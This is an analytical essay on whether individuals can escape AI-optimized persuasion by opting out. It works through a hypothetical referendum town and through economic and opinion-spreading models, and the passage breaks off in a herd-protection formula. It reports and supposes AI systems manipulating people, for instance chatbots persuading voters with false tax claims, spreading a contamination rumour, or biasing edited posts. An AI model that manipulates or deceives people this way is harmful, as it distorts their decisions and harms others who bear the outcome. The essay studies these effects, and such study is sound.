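# Individual opt-out and collective defense against AI-optimized persuasion

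## What opting out would have to achieve

AI-optimized persuasion is communication from an AI system that has been trained, instructed or selected to change what people believe or do. An opt-out is any step a person takes alone to avoid it, such as not using chatbots or leaving a social media platform. A collective remedy is a step by a government, or by a large group of people acting together, that changes what reaches everybody, such as a ban, a duty on companies or a joint agreement to abstain. The choice between them has become pressing because AI systems now change people's minds in text conversations more effectively than expert human persuaders, including champion debaters, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

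A hypothetical town of 10,000 voters will soon hold a referendum on selling its water company. One voter has never used a chatbot and has no plans to start, but 6,000 of the others use one. Some ask it how the sale would affect their bills. Some reply to a text message from the buyer's campaign without much wondering who or what is answering. The first voter does neither, but her brother-in-law tells her about a figure that came from one of those chats, and if the sale goes through, she will pay the new owner's prices like everyone else.

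Many people are in her position. In February 2026, 51 percent of US adults did not use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). Most of them probably never thought of this as self-defense, but if avoiding chatbots protects people, about half of US adults already have that protection.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses "persuasion" broadly, to mean any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behavior. Social psychologists usually mean something narrower, a short-term change in attitude, which they measure by surveying people before and after a message. Communication scholars also count behavior and lasting changes of belief, as Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) point out in *A Research Agenda for Studying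 LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*. The difference matters for the water referendum because a resident who warms to the sale on Tuesday and has forgotten why by polling day has not harmed the neighbors.

Researchers also disagree on whether persuasion requires intent. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) count any change a system makes to its users' beliefs as AI persuasion, and they deliberately leave out intent. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who decided in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, though nobody at Google had set out to convince him. AI-optimized persuasion is a narrower idea in that it excludes effects the system wasn't trained to produce, such as LaMDA's effect on Lemoine. It is wider in that it isn't limited to users, so it includes the voter in the water town, who doesn't use the campaign's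 AI but can still get texts from it.

An AI system can be optimized to persuade even if no human wants to persuade anyone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommender system, the software that chooses what a platform shows next, whose training rewards it for keeping people engaged. Steering users into a long video series might score well, because people who have already put hours into something tend to continue. Although the engineers asked only for engagement, the system counts as AI-optimized persuasion because its training rewarded a change in what people do.

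Manipulation is harder to define. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence that the listener can examine and reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction and calls it contentious in practice.

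The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) reviews several ways philosophers have tried to distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion. One proposal is that manipulation is hidden influence. That fits misdirection, but nagging and peer pressure are common examples of manipulation, and people notice when they are subjected to them. Another is that manipulation tricks people into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or undeserved guilt, but nagging is a problem for that account too. A third treats manipulation as pressure short of coercion, which covers nagging but not lies that involve no pressure. Appeals to emotion are difficult for all three accounts. Graphic pictures of smoking's effects on the body work on feelings and may tell the smoker nothing new, yet they are not obviously manipulative. Some philosophers have concluded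 that no definition will cover all the cases.

Legislators have had to draw a line anyway, and Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits an AI practice only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behavior, or aim to, by impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban covers systems that pick up manipulative techniques without any human intending it, while transparent persuasion stays lawful. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation and do not bind the courts, as the Commission acknowledged in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The article's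 own wording is useful for the voter's case because the harm may fall on the person whose behavior the system distorted or on "another person", which allows for a victim who had no contact with the system.

The distinction between persuasion and manipulation matters less for abstainers than the long dispute over it might suggest. Akbulut and colleagues separate process harm, the wrong done to someone whose reasoning the manipulator bypasses, whatever happens next, from outcome harm, the damage that follows if the attempt works. A person who has no contact with the manipulator escapes the process harm but not necessarily the outcome. Akbulut and colleagues have the target's own interests in mind when they discuss outcomes, but a vote or a purchase can also affect other people, whether the argument behind it was manipulative or fair. A chatbot that gave the town's residents only accurate facts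 that favored the sale could swing the referendum without meeting most definitions of manipulation.

### Ways of opting out, from cheap to costly

The easiest step is to change a setting, for example by turning off personalized advertising or a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. This takes a minute or two and gives the system less information for tailoring messages, but the messages still arrive.

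A monthly subscription to an ad-free version removes only the advertisements. It doesn't change what a chatbot writes in its ordinary answers or what other people post with an AI's help.

A filter is software that removes or flags suspect messages before a person acts on them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents one such tool, an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in a language model's output. Filters take attention, since somebody has to read the warnings. They also depend on a definition of manipulation, which is disputed. A tool that looks for manipulation should, by its own standard, let through the accurate, one-sided case for selling the water company.

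Avoiding chatbots altogether means giving up their benefits, and some people use them for a large part of the working day. It is also hard to do completely, because AI-written text appears in search results too. Sixty percent of US adults say they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and only 30 percent say they do not, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026). Someone who wanted to abstain completely would also have to change how they search the web.

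Leaving social media usually requires the biggest sacrifice, because people lose touch with friends, miss local news, and sometimes lose customers. The reason to consider it is that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, including posts in political forums. But political campaigns can still reach people who leave by phone. Campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and some reportedly use AI to carry on the conversation when a voter replies.

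This order is only approximate. For example, someone who drafts letters with a chatbot all day would give up a social media account they rarely use long before giving up the chatbot.

### Three conditions

Opting out would be enough to protect the voter if all of the following were true:

1. She can avoid direct exposure to AI-optimized persuasion.
2. Other people do not pass its influence on to her.
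3. She does not bear the results of what it leads other people to do.

Evidence about opting out, whether from economic theory, experiments or the history of advertising law, is useful here to the extent that it bears on one of these conditions. Each condition can fail separately, and the implications depend on which one fails.

If the problem is that she cannot avoid direct exposure, better tools for individuals might still solve it. A reliable label or a working filter would let her opt out, although it might take a law to make companies provide one. If the influence reaches her through other people, such as her brother-in-law, her own settings and subscriptions won't block it. She can still weigh what he tells her, but she may do so less carefully than she would with an advertisement, since she trusts him and has no way of knowing where he got it.

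If she bears the results of what others do, nothing she does with her own attention will help. Suppose that without AI the town would reject the sale by 5,100 votes to 4,900. Persuasive chatbots then win over 300 opponents among the 6,000 users, or one user in twenty, and the sale passes by 5,200 to 4,800. The voter's own opinion hasn't changed, but her water company has a new owner. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people who took no part in an activity and that the activity's price does not reflect.

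When the third condition fails, opting out does not protect the voter from the result, but that alone does not show that anyone has wronged her or that a ban would be an improvement. In any democracy, losing voters live with what the winners decided, and somebody always tried to persuade the winners. Burtell and Woodside themselves observe that democratic elections depend on the possibility of persuasion. Justifying a ban therefore requires showing that the influence is worse than ordinary campaigning in some respect. It might be manipulative or false, or it might favor whichever side can afford the strongest system; Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a campaign with the most capable AI could beat a rival with the stronger case. It also requires showing that the ban would do more good than harm, because AI persuasion can benefit people who never use it. If a chatbot talks a man out of a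 false belief about a vaccine, his neighbors gain from that without having opened the app.

Each condition can be met in part, so the sizes of the effects matter. A step that cuts the voter's exposure by 90% may be worth taking, and the influence that reaches the voter through relatives may be too small to worry about.

### How to read the numbers

Persuasion studies often ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. If the average rating for selling the water company rises from 40 to 45, the effect is 5 percentage points. (The figures in these examples are invented.) Researchers use the same unit for shares of people, so support that rises from 40 to 45 percent of voters has also gone up by 5 points. The two changes are different, because the average rating can rise 5 points when everybody warms slightly to the sale and nobody changes sides.

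Studies use different scales, so researchers often express an effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers vary. If five people rate the sale at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, the average is 50 and the standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from 50) is about 14 points. A 5-point shift is then a little over a third of a standard deviation. A half-point shift on a 1-to-7 scale with a standard deviation of 1.4 is also a little over a third, so the two results are roughly comparable.

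Opinions also drift for reasons unrelated to the experiment, so a study needs a control group. Suppose researchers randomly divide 200 residents into two equal groups. One group discusses the sale with a persuasive chatbot, and the other, the control group, chats with it about cooking. Ratings rise from 40 to 47 in the first group and from 40 to 42 in the control group. The effect is the difference between the two increases, 5 points. What that number means depends on what the control group does. Hackenburg and colleagues had theirs chat about a neutral topic, so their effects include everything that a persuasive conversation contributes. Akbulut and colleagues had theirs read information cards that favored one side, so their effects include only what a conversation adds to one-sided reading and should be smaller.

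Control groups can be influenced indirectly, which is a particular problem for the question of opting out. If the two hundred residents all live in the same town, some of the people who talked about cooking will hear the case for the sale from people who talked about the sale. That might explain the 2-point rise in the control group, but the calculation subtracts the rise as background drift. An ordinary experiment of this kind relies on the assumption that people do not pass influence on, which is the second condition, so it cannot test that condition.

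A 95 percent confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate from a sample is. If a study were repeated many times, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. If a study estimates an effect of 2 points with an interval from −1 to 5, researchers would report no statistically significant effect because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes 5 points, and a shift of that size among chatbot users was enough to reverse the outcome of the water referendum. Small studies produce wide intervals, so a null result from a small study is weak evidence of safety.

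The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone who was offered a treatment, whether or not they took it up. Suppose researchers offer 100 randomly chosen people money to leave a platform and only 60 go. If leaving shifts the views of those 60 by 5 points on average and the other 40 don't change, the intention-to-treat effect is 3 points. Researchers include the 40 because people who leave may differ from people who stay. If those who left were already light users, for example, dropping the 40 would leave a group that is no longer comparable to the people who weren't offered money. The 5-point figure measures the effect of leaving on those who left, but a government considering an easier way out for everyone would want the 3-point figure.

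## Economic theory: when persuading one person harms another

Suppose that AI-optimized persuasion would cost the voter in the water town $280 over a year. A chatbot would talk her into buying a $50 kitchen filter she doesn't need. Her bills would rise by $200 after the sale. She would spend an extra $30 on bottled water because a rumor from a chatbot had led her neighbors to stock up, which raised the price. If she opts out, she saves the $50.

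Economists would write her welfare as a function of three things:

W = f(b, D, o)

Here b is what she believes, D is the collective decision, and o is how other people behave. Opting out sets her own exposure to zero, which protects b, at least if nobody passes the influence on to her (network models cover that case). It doesn't change other people's exposure, which continues to affect D and o. Her own vote also affects D, but only slightly, because she is one of 10,000 voters.

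Economic studies usually assume that a product doesn't affect people who don't use it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) drop that assumption for social media, where people may keep using a platform they would prefer not to exist. They call the effect of other people's use on a non-user "non-consumer surplus". The voter's remaining $230 is a similar negative surplus, but a non-user in their account can escape the harm by joining the platform, whereas the voter pays the higher water bills whether or not she uses a chatbot.

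The third term, o, matters only if AI changes what people do as well as what they think. In two experiments with 14,779 people, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on behavior, including signing real petitions and giving money to charity.

### A vote with a million voters

The decision term can be large even if most people never talk to the persuader. In a hypothetical electorate of 1,000,000 voters, 49 percent favor a measure and 40 percent talk to a chatbot that argues for it. If the chatbot raises support among those 400,000 people by 1 percentage point, it adds 4,000 votes, and the measure fails with 49.4 percent. If it raises their support by 20 points, it adds 80,000 votes, and the measure passes with 57 percent.

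Final support equals starting support plus the effect multiplied by the share of voters exposed. The measure starts 1 point short of half, so it passes once that product exceeds 1 point. With 40 percent of voters exposed, the effect has to exceed 2.5 points. With an effect of 20 points, exposing just over 5 percent of voters is enough, so nearly 950,000 people could opt out of exposure and still live under the measure.

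Each person who leaves the group of 400,000 by abstaining lowers the expected yes vote by a fifth of a vote. The measure would fail only if at least 350,000 of them left.

The effects in this example are changes in votes, not in ratings of agreement. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes and on behavior were correlated, so a system that shifts opinions a lot may not shift votes by a similar amount.

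A persuader who needs only a majority also has no reason to pay for more support than that. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models a ruling elite that can pay to shift public opinion, where each additional point costs more than the last. In the final period of the simplest version, the elite does nothing if the majority already agrees with it or if opinion is too far away to be worth shifting. Otherwise it raises support to exactly one half, which is enough in the model for the elite to choose the policy.

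How far the elite will shift public opinion depends on the price of persuasion. As an invented example, suppose the policy is worth 100 to the elite and a shift of x points costs x squared. The elite will pay for a shift of up to 10 points, so it can win any vote where support starts at 40 percent or above. If AI cuts the cost to a quarter, the elite will pay for up to 20 points and can win votes where support starts as low as 30 percent.

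Kunievsky also finds that an elite whose preferred policy may change has a reason to keep the public evenly divided, because it can easily swing a divided public the other way. None of this shows that voters are worse off, since the elite in the model may be benevolent and may recognize the better policy before the public does.

### A contest between two persuaders

Most campaigns have an opponent. Suppose two rival campaigns each decide whether to buy AI persuasion, which costs 3. If only one buys it, that campaign takes 5 from its rival, for a net gain of 2. If both buy it, the effects cancel and each loses the 3 it spent.

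| | B stays silent | B persuades |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A loses 5, B gains 2 |
| **A persuades** | A gains 2, B loses 5 | A loses 3, B loses 3 |

If campaign B is silent, campaign A gains 2 by persuading and nothing by staying silent. If B persuades, A loses 3 by persuading and 5 by staying silent. So A does better by persuading in either case. The same is true of B, so both persuade and each loses 3, although both would have preferred mutual silence. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If only A stops persuading, its loss grows from 3 to 5, but a limit that binds both campaigns saves each of them 3.

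If persuasion costs 6, neither campaign buys it, because each would be spending 6 to take 5 or avoid losing 5. If the price falls to 3, both campaigns start buying and both end up worse off. A further fall to 1 makes the contest less wasteful but doesn't end it.

Economists have debated this kind of waste in commercial advertising for about a century. Alfred Marshall called advertising combative when it only moves buyers from one firm to another, according to Bagwell's (2003) survey, *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*. The survey includes a 1976 study by Lambin of 107 brands in eight Western European countries, which found that advertising raised a brand's own sales and lowered its rivals'. Rivals often responded to a campaign by advertising more, and Lambin found only limited evidence that advertising enlarged the market. This is close to the bottom right cell of the table, but the pattern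 isn't universal. In the US orange market, more advertising by the industry went with higher total sales.

Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman argued in 1978 that even a monopolist advertises too much if the advertising raises its price. Suppose 100 customers pay $10 each for a product, and a $40 campaign lets the firm charge $10.50 without changing its sales. The firm takes in another $50, for a net gain of $10. Its customers lose $50, so the firm and its customers together lose the $40 that the campaign cost. The firm runs the campaign anyway because it doesn't bear its customers' loss.

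This reasoning holds only if advertising does nothing useful for the people who see it. Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, objected that Dixit and Norman had ignored gains that arise when there is more than one consumer. For example, the campaign creates value if it moves some of the 100 units to people who want them more. Bagwell concludes that a monopolist may well advertise too little, because it can't capture all the benefit to its customers. With several competing firms, theory alone doesn't settle whether they advertise too much or too little.

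The contest between two campaigns has the same gap, because the payoffs leave out the audience. The campaigns waste 6 between them, but if voters learn something worth more than 6 from hearing both, a limit that suits the campaigns is bad for everybody else. Rivals who agree to stop advertising may be cutting pointless spending or avoiding competition.

### Why voters have little reason to check

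When a voter studies a measure before voting on it, most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose the right decision is worth $1,000 to each of 1,000,000 voters, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that a single vote settles it. An evening of study that turns her vote from wrong to right is worth a tenth of a cent to her and $1,000 to the electorate. If the evening takes time she values at $20, she has no financial reason to study.

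Economists call this rational ignorance. Anthony Downs described it in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), in a passage quoted in OpenStax's *Voter Participation and Costs of Elections*. In another passage, quoted by the blogger DBx (2017), Downs points out that a voter gets the benefits of a well-informed electorate however little she knows, and can't produce those benefits alone if everyone else is badly informed. So, he writes, "the individual is motivated to shirk his share of the costs".

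Being well informed is therefore partly a public good, meaning it benefits people whether or not they contributed to it. It is only partly public because someone who studies water prices may also find a way to lower her own bill. The same reasoning applies to resisting persuasion. Checking a chatbot's claim about the measure takes time, and nearly all of the benefit goes to other voters, so even people who are good at checking will do less of it than the electorate would want.

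Opting out doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse. A chatbot can cut the time it takes to learn about a ballot measure from an evening to a few minutes. If its answers are accurate, a voter who opts out may know less than if she had used it, which is a small loss to everyone the result affects.

### What other people's data reveal

Campaigns may still learn how to persuade a person who shares no data, because firms can often infer what she is like from data about people who resemble her or know her. Choi, Jeon and Kim (2019), in *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities*, cite MIT students who found that they could predict whether a man was gay from the sexuality of his Facebook friends, even if he had told Facebook nothing on the subject.

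Choi and colleagues built a model in which consumers understand exactly what they are agreeing to when they share data. The firm still collects too much, because each person who agrees ignores what their data reveal about others. Better education wouldn't help, since nobody in the model is making a mistake.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) calculates the loss to a person who refuses to share her data. Her loss is v × I, where v is the value she puts on privacy and I is "leaked information", the reduction in the platform's squared error when it estimates her characteristics. Even if she shares nothing, the error falls whenever other people share data that is informative about her.

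For example, suppose two users' characteristics have a correlation of 0.9, and each person's data measure that person with noise as large as the natural variation between people. If both share their data, the formula gives a 63 percent reduction in the platform's squared error about the second user. If she refuses and only the first user shares, the reduction is still about 40 percent. If their characteristics were uncorrelated, her refusal would lower the reduction from 50 percent to zero.

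This also drives down the price of data. Once the first user has sold his data, the second has less to protect and will accept less money. Her data then reveal more about him, so his price falls too. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the two users' data are almost perfectly correlated, and the platform gets both sets for close to nothing, even if the second user cares a lot about her privacy. People who sell their data cheaply may therefore be responding sensibly to what others have already given away. Competition between platforms doesn't fix the problem and can make it worse.

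One person's data can also help other people. In *The Economics of Social Data*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020) give the example of drivers whose location data help others avoid traffic. But a seller who buys similar information from a data company can use it to raise prices. They also find that when consumers in a market are alike, the company may prefer to sell anonymous data about the whole market. A person can therefore keep her name out of the data and still face a price based on data about people like her.

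Consent rules miss much of this harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that they govern data collection, whereas people who shared nothing are harmed by inferences from data that someone else validly agreed to share. Addressing that harm requires rules on inference, such as a ban on using the data to make those inferences, or technical limits on what a query can reveal about any one person. Choi and colleagues add that an opt-in requirement may achieve little if the firm can offer a discount to people who opt in.

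The data problem is probably less serious for persuasion, though, than for privacy or prices. A profile of the voter helps a campaign only if it can reach her, which means she has already failed to avoid direct exposure. Personalization also adds less to an AI system's persuasiveness than training it to persuade does, according to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025).

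### When influence is a harm

As it stands, the model also counts ordinary campaigning as a harm, because campaigning changes D too. Burtell and Woodside mention *Silent Spring*, which warned of the dangers of the pesticide DDT, partly through a story about a fictional town silenced by pesticides. The book contributed to the ban on DDT, and the manufacturers lost business because of what other people had read. Few would say that the manufacturers deserved protection from the book, since nobody has a right to have other citizens' opinions stay the same.

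If the measure is good, the 80,000 people whom the chatbot persuaded may even have helped the abstainer. Anyone who calls the chatbot's influence a harm needs to explain what was wrong with it.

What the chatbot says might be false. Suppose the 80,000 switched because it told them that the measure would lower their taxes, when it will actually raise them, and that all of them would switch back if they knew. Then the measure passes with 57 percent although only 49 percent of informed voters would want it. The abstainer loses because of a mistake that the people who made it would want to undo, not just because others disagree with her. This seems to me the clearest case of influence as a harmful externality, but it doesn't cover the many political arguments that consist of predictions and selected truths.

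Manipulation doesn't require a false statement. If the chatbot won the 80,000 over by exploiting their fears or wearing them down, their votes are poor evidence of what they judge best, and the other voters have grounds for complaint.

Concentrated control can be a problem even when every statement is accurate. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that a large group of mediocre judges can decide very well. If each of 1,000,000 voters has a 51 percent chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is almost certain to be right. But suppose one system advises 400,000 of them and, by its choice of facts, lowers their chance to 48 percent. The average falls to 49.8 percent, and the majority is almost certain to be wrong, because the errors the system causes all push in the same direction and don't cancel out.

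It is unclear whether AI will concentrate influence in this way. Because AI outperformed expert persuaders as well as ordinary people, Hackenburg and colleagues expect that powerful groups could use it to replace the professionals they now employ in text-based campaigns. The companies that supply the AI might then gain power, even if every campaign had equal access to it. But they also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals.

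Competing persuaders may also leave people better informed than they would be if no one tried to persuade them. Chicago School economists made this argument for advertising in the 1960s, stressing that it tells buyers what is for sale and at what price. Bagwell's survey has some evidence for it. After the US Supreme Court overturned Rhode Island's ban on advertising liquor prices in 1996, stores substantially cut the prices of the products they advertised, though other prices hardly changed. Two competing AI campaigns might likewise each give voters facts that the other leaves out and that voters would not have looked for themselves. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that models were most persuasive when they filled their conversations with fact-checkable claims, which is encouraging if the claims are true.

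Opposing persuasion cancels out only if the same people hear both sides and the two sides are about equally persuasive. In the million-voter example, if an opposing chatbot talks to the same 400,000 people and moves them 20 points back, support stays at 49 percent and the measure fails. If it moves them only 15 points back, the remaining 5-point shift among them adds 2 points to total support, and the measure passes with 51 percent. Kunievsky also finds that when two opposed elites take turns in power, each has a reason to push opinion to a point that its rival would find hard to reverse, so competition does not necessarily produce a lively debate.

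Voters also find it harder than shoppers to learn from being misled. Phillip Nelson, one of the economists in Bagwell's survey, argued that sellers of good products gain more from advertising because their customers come back. Someone who buys bad coffee can taste it and change brands. A voter sees what happens after the measure passes but not what would have happened if it had failed, so a campaign that misled her may not lose her support.

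## Models of how beliefs reach people who avoided the source

Theorists have several models of how other people could pass a chatbot's influence on to a voter who avoided it. In averaging models, people move toward the opinions of those around them. In cascade models, they copy each other's choices, and in contagion models, beliefs spread from person to person like an infection. The models make different predictions about how much damage one persuaded person can do and what would stop it.

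### Averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the simplest averaging model in 1974. Each person's opinion is a number. In every round, people replace their opinion with a weighted average of their own and those of the people they listen to, and the weights never change.

Suppose the voter's brother-in-law gives his own view of the sale a weight of 0.8 and hers 0.2. She gives her own view 0.7 and his 0.3. They start in agreement, and then a chatbot moves him 10 points toward selling. After one round of talk, he is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 points more in favor of selling than at the start, and she is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3 points more in favor.

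| Round | Brother-in-law (user) | Voter (abstainer) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 5.25 |
| Long run | 6 | 6 |

In each round, he moves 20 percent of the way toward her view and she moves 30 percent of the way toward his. She moves 3 points for every 2 he moves, so he covers 4 of the original 10 points between them and she covers 6. If she gave his view a weight of only 0.1, they would meet at 3.3 points instead of 6.

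Her abstention still does some good. If the chatbot had moved them both by 10 points, both would have stayed there. Because she didn't use it, her belief shifts by only 6 points, and she also talks him back by 4.

This assumes that the chatbot persuades him only once. Suppose instead that he goes back to it every round and it always argues for a position 10 points above where he started. He gives it a weight of only 0.1 and divides the other 0.9 between himself and the voter as before. The first round moves him 1 point and her not at all. But the two can't settle below 10. If both were at 6, the chatbot would pull him up another 0.4 points in the next round, and he would then pull her up. She passes 5 points in the fourteenth round, and in the long run both reach 10, because the chatbot's position is the only one that never moves.

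Real people are more stubborn than this. In a variant by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, people always give some weight to the opinion they started with. If the voter gives a fifth of her weight to her first opinion and divides the rest as before, she settles at 3 points and her brother-in-law at 5.5, even though he keeps going back to the chatbot.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) applies this variant to AI systems that edit social media posts. Language models asked to improve people's posts on contested topics without changing the meaning still shifted the opinions expressed, for instance toward gun control and against atheism. In the simplest version of the paper's model, the AI acts like an "invisible neighbor" of every user, with a fixed opinion.

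They also derived how much a network amplifies the bias. Let λ be the weight people keep on their first opinion and m the share of a writer's position that survives the editing. If everybody's posts go through the AI, and everybody is equally stubborn and equally influential, the long-run shift in average opinion equals the one-off bias multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9, the multiplier is about 1.9. With λ = 0.1 it is about 4.7.

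Tsirtsis and colleagues ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users. When 60 percent of users had an AI edit their posts on abortion, the average opinion of the whole network shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, the highest ratio across the settings tried. The other 40 percent never used the AI and were exposed to its influence only through other people's posts. The amplification comes from a formula for how people influence each other, not from observing them. Nobody had trained the AI to push opinion in these directions, so this isn't AI-optimized persuasion, but a deliberate bias would spread through the same equations in the model.

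AI systems also learn from the people they influence. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends DeGroot's model by adding an AI that keeps a running average of the population's beliefs. Users mix its answers into their own beliefs. As long as influence can travel from anyone to anyone else, everyone converges on the same belief, even if only one person uses the AI. A complete abstainer therefore ends up believing what the users believe. This may improve the abstainer's beliefs, since the AI can pool knowledge scattered across the population. But if it retrains too quickly on beliefs it has already shaped, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves on conversation alone across a broad range of networks.

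### Information cascades

Influence in DeGroot's model is proportional, so a push half as large moves the abstainer half as far. Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) describe a process in which one person's mistake can decide what thousands of others do. In this process, called an information cascade, a run of people copy earlier choices and disregard their own information, which can be reasonable for each of them.

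Suppose the town's residents decide one after another whether to back the sale. The sale is equally likely to be good or bad for the town, and everyone wants to make the right choice. Each resident has a private clue that is right 70 percent of the time, independently of everyone else's. Residents can see earlier residents' choices but not their clues, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

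The first resident follows her clue, so the second can work out what it was. If his own clue agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel and he tosses the coin. The first two choices can come out in three ways:

- Both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.595.
- Both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.195.
- They differ with probability 0.21.

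If the first two residents agree, the third copies them whatever her own clue is, because their choices together are stronger evidence than one clue. Later residents can't learn her clue from her choice, so the fourth faces the same decision and copies too, as does everyone after him. If the first two differ, their choices cancel out and the next pair starts over. Eventually some pair agrees, and the chance that it agrees on the wrong choice is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or 24.7 percent. Copying is still slightly better than acting alone, since residents who choose late are right 75 percent of the time and a single clue is right 70 percent of the time.

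The risk of a wrong cascade rises if a chatbot always steers the first resident to the wrong choice without anyone knowing. The second resident's clue is wrong 30 percent of the time, and he then makes the same choice as her. The other 70 percent of the time, his clue conflicts with her choice, so he flips a coin and chooses wrong in half of those cases. A wrong cascade therefore starts at once with probability 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65. In the remaining 35 percent of cases, the first two choices cancel out, and the next pair faces the usual 24.7 percent risk. The total risk is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.247, or about 74 percent.

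Only one resident used the chatbot, and everyone after her abstained. A resident who decides late would be right 70 percent of the time if she ignored her neighbors and trusted her own clue, but only 26 percent of the time if she copied them. Opting out of copying would protect her, but she has no reason to, because as far as she knows, copying is more likely to give her the right answer.

The problem is worse if the others believe the first resident is even slightly better informed than they are. The second resident then defers to her whatever his own clue is, and the rest follow, so a wrong cascade is certain if a chatbot has misled her. In their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) call someone in her position a fashion leader. A neighbor who seems to have looked into the matter, perhaps with an AI's help, could easily become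 one.

Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on little evidence. After one has begun, publishing one more clue, no better than the one each resident already has, can be enough to make people consult their own clues again. A correction to the whole town could therefore work even if it is not very authoritative. But if the announcement comes before anyone has chosen and is slightly more accurate than a private clue, everybody follows it, and the town is right only a little over 70 percent of the time, less often than with no announcement.

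People mostly avoid the problem when they share their reasons along with their choices. If every resident could see every earlier clue, the evidence would accumulate and a large town would almost certainly settle on the right choice, even if one resident had been misled. In this model, a brother-in-law who explains where he got his figure is much less dangerous than one who only puts up a yard sign.

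US presidential primaries fit the theory better than a referendum does, because states vote in sequence, whereas people vote in a referendum in secret and mostly on the same day. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite research finding that John Kerry's early victories in 2004 won him support in later contests. They also describe field experiments in which professional investors at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistakes despite having information to the contrary.

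The 74 percent figure depends on nobody suspecting the first resident. Poojary and Berry (2020), in *Observational Learning with Fake Agents*, studied buyers who know that some earlier purchases are fake but can't tell which. Sensible buyers give each purchase less weight but still give each refusal full weight, because fakes never refuse. When clues are right 70 percent of the time, starting a buying cascade takes at least three purchases in a row once about 31 percent of buyers are fake, and at least four once about 48 percent are.

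By Poojary and Berry's formulas, a very small number of fakes lowers the chance of a buying cascade for a bad product from 15.5 percent to about 13.8 percent, because buyers discount every purchase and there are too few fakes to make up for it. (The starting figure is below 24.7 percent because their buyers break ties by following their own clue.) This discounting hurts honest sellers more than fakers, since the chance of a buying cascade for a good product falls from 84 percent to 75 percent.

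### Contagion and herd protection

Epidemiologists describe a disease by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people each carrier infects when nobody has any protection. For a rumor, a carrier is someone who believes it and passes it on. The rumor grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

Suppose a chatbot convinces 300 people in the water town that the reservoir is contaminated. If R is 0.5, they convince 150 others, who convince 75 more, and so on, adding about 300 believers in total. Halving the number of people the chatbot convinces would also halve the number who catch the rumor from them. If R is 1.5, each generation of believers is 50% larger than the last until people left to convince become scarce. Starting with 150 believers instead of 300 would then mostly delay the spread, by about two generations.

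In this model, a person who avoids chatbots won't start the rumor, but she can pick it up from a neighbor as easily as anyone else.

To stop a rumor with R above 1, enough people have to resist it. Suppose a share c of the population has complete protection. A carrier who would have convinced R people now convinces only R × (1 − c), because the others don't listen. The rumor shrinks if that number is below 1, which happens when

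c > 1 − 1/R

R is the average number of people each believer would convince in a population with no resistance. To stop a rumor from spreading widely, a third of the population needs protection if R = 1.5, and two thirds if R = 3. Herd protection then keeps everyone else safe, although they have done nothing. So when someone learns to resist a rumor, for example by spending an evening checking facts, much of the benefit goes to other people.

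Protection against persuasion is rarely complete. If it blocks a share e of the attempts, each carrier convinces R × (1 − ec) people, and the condition becomes

c > (1 − 1/R) / e
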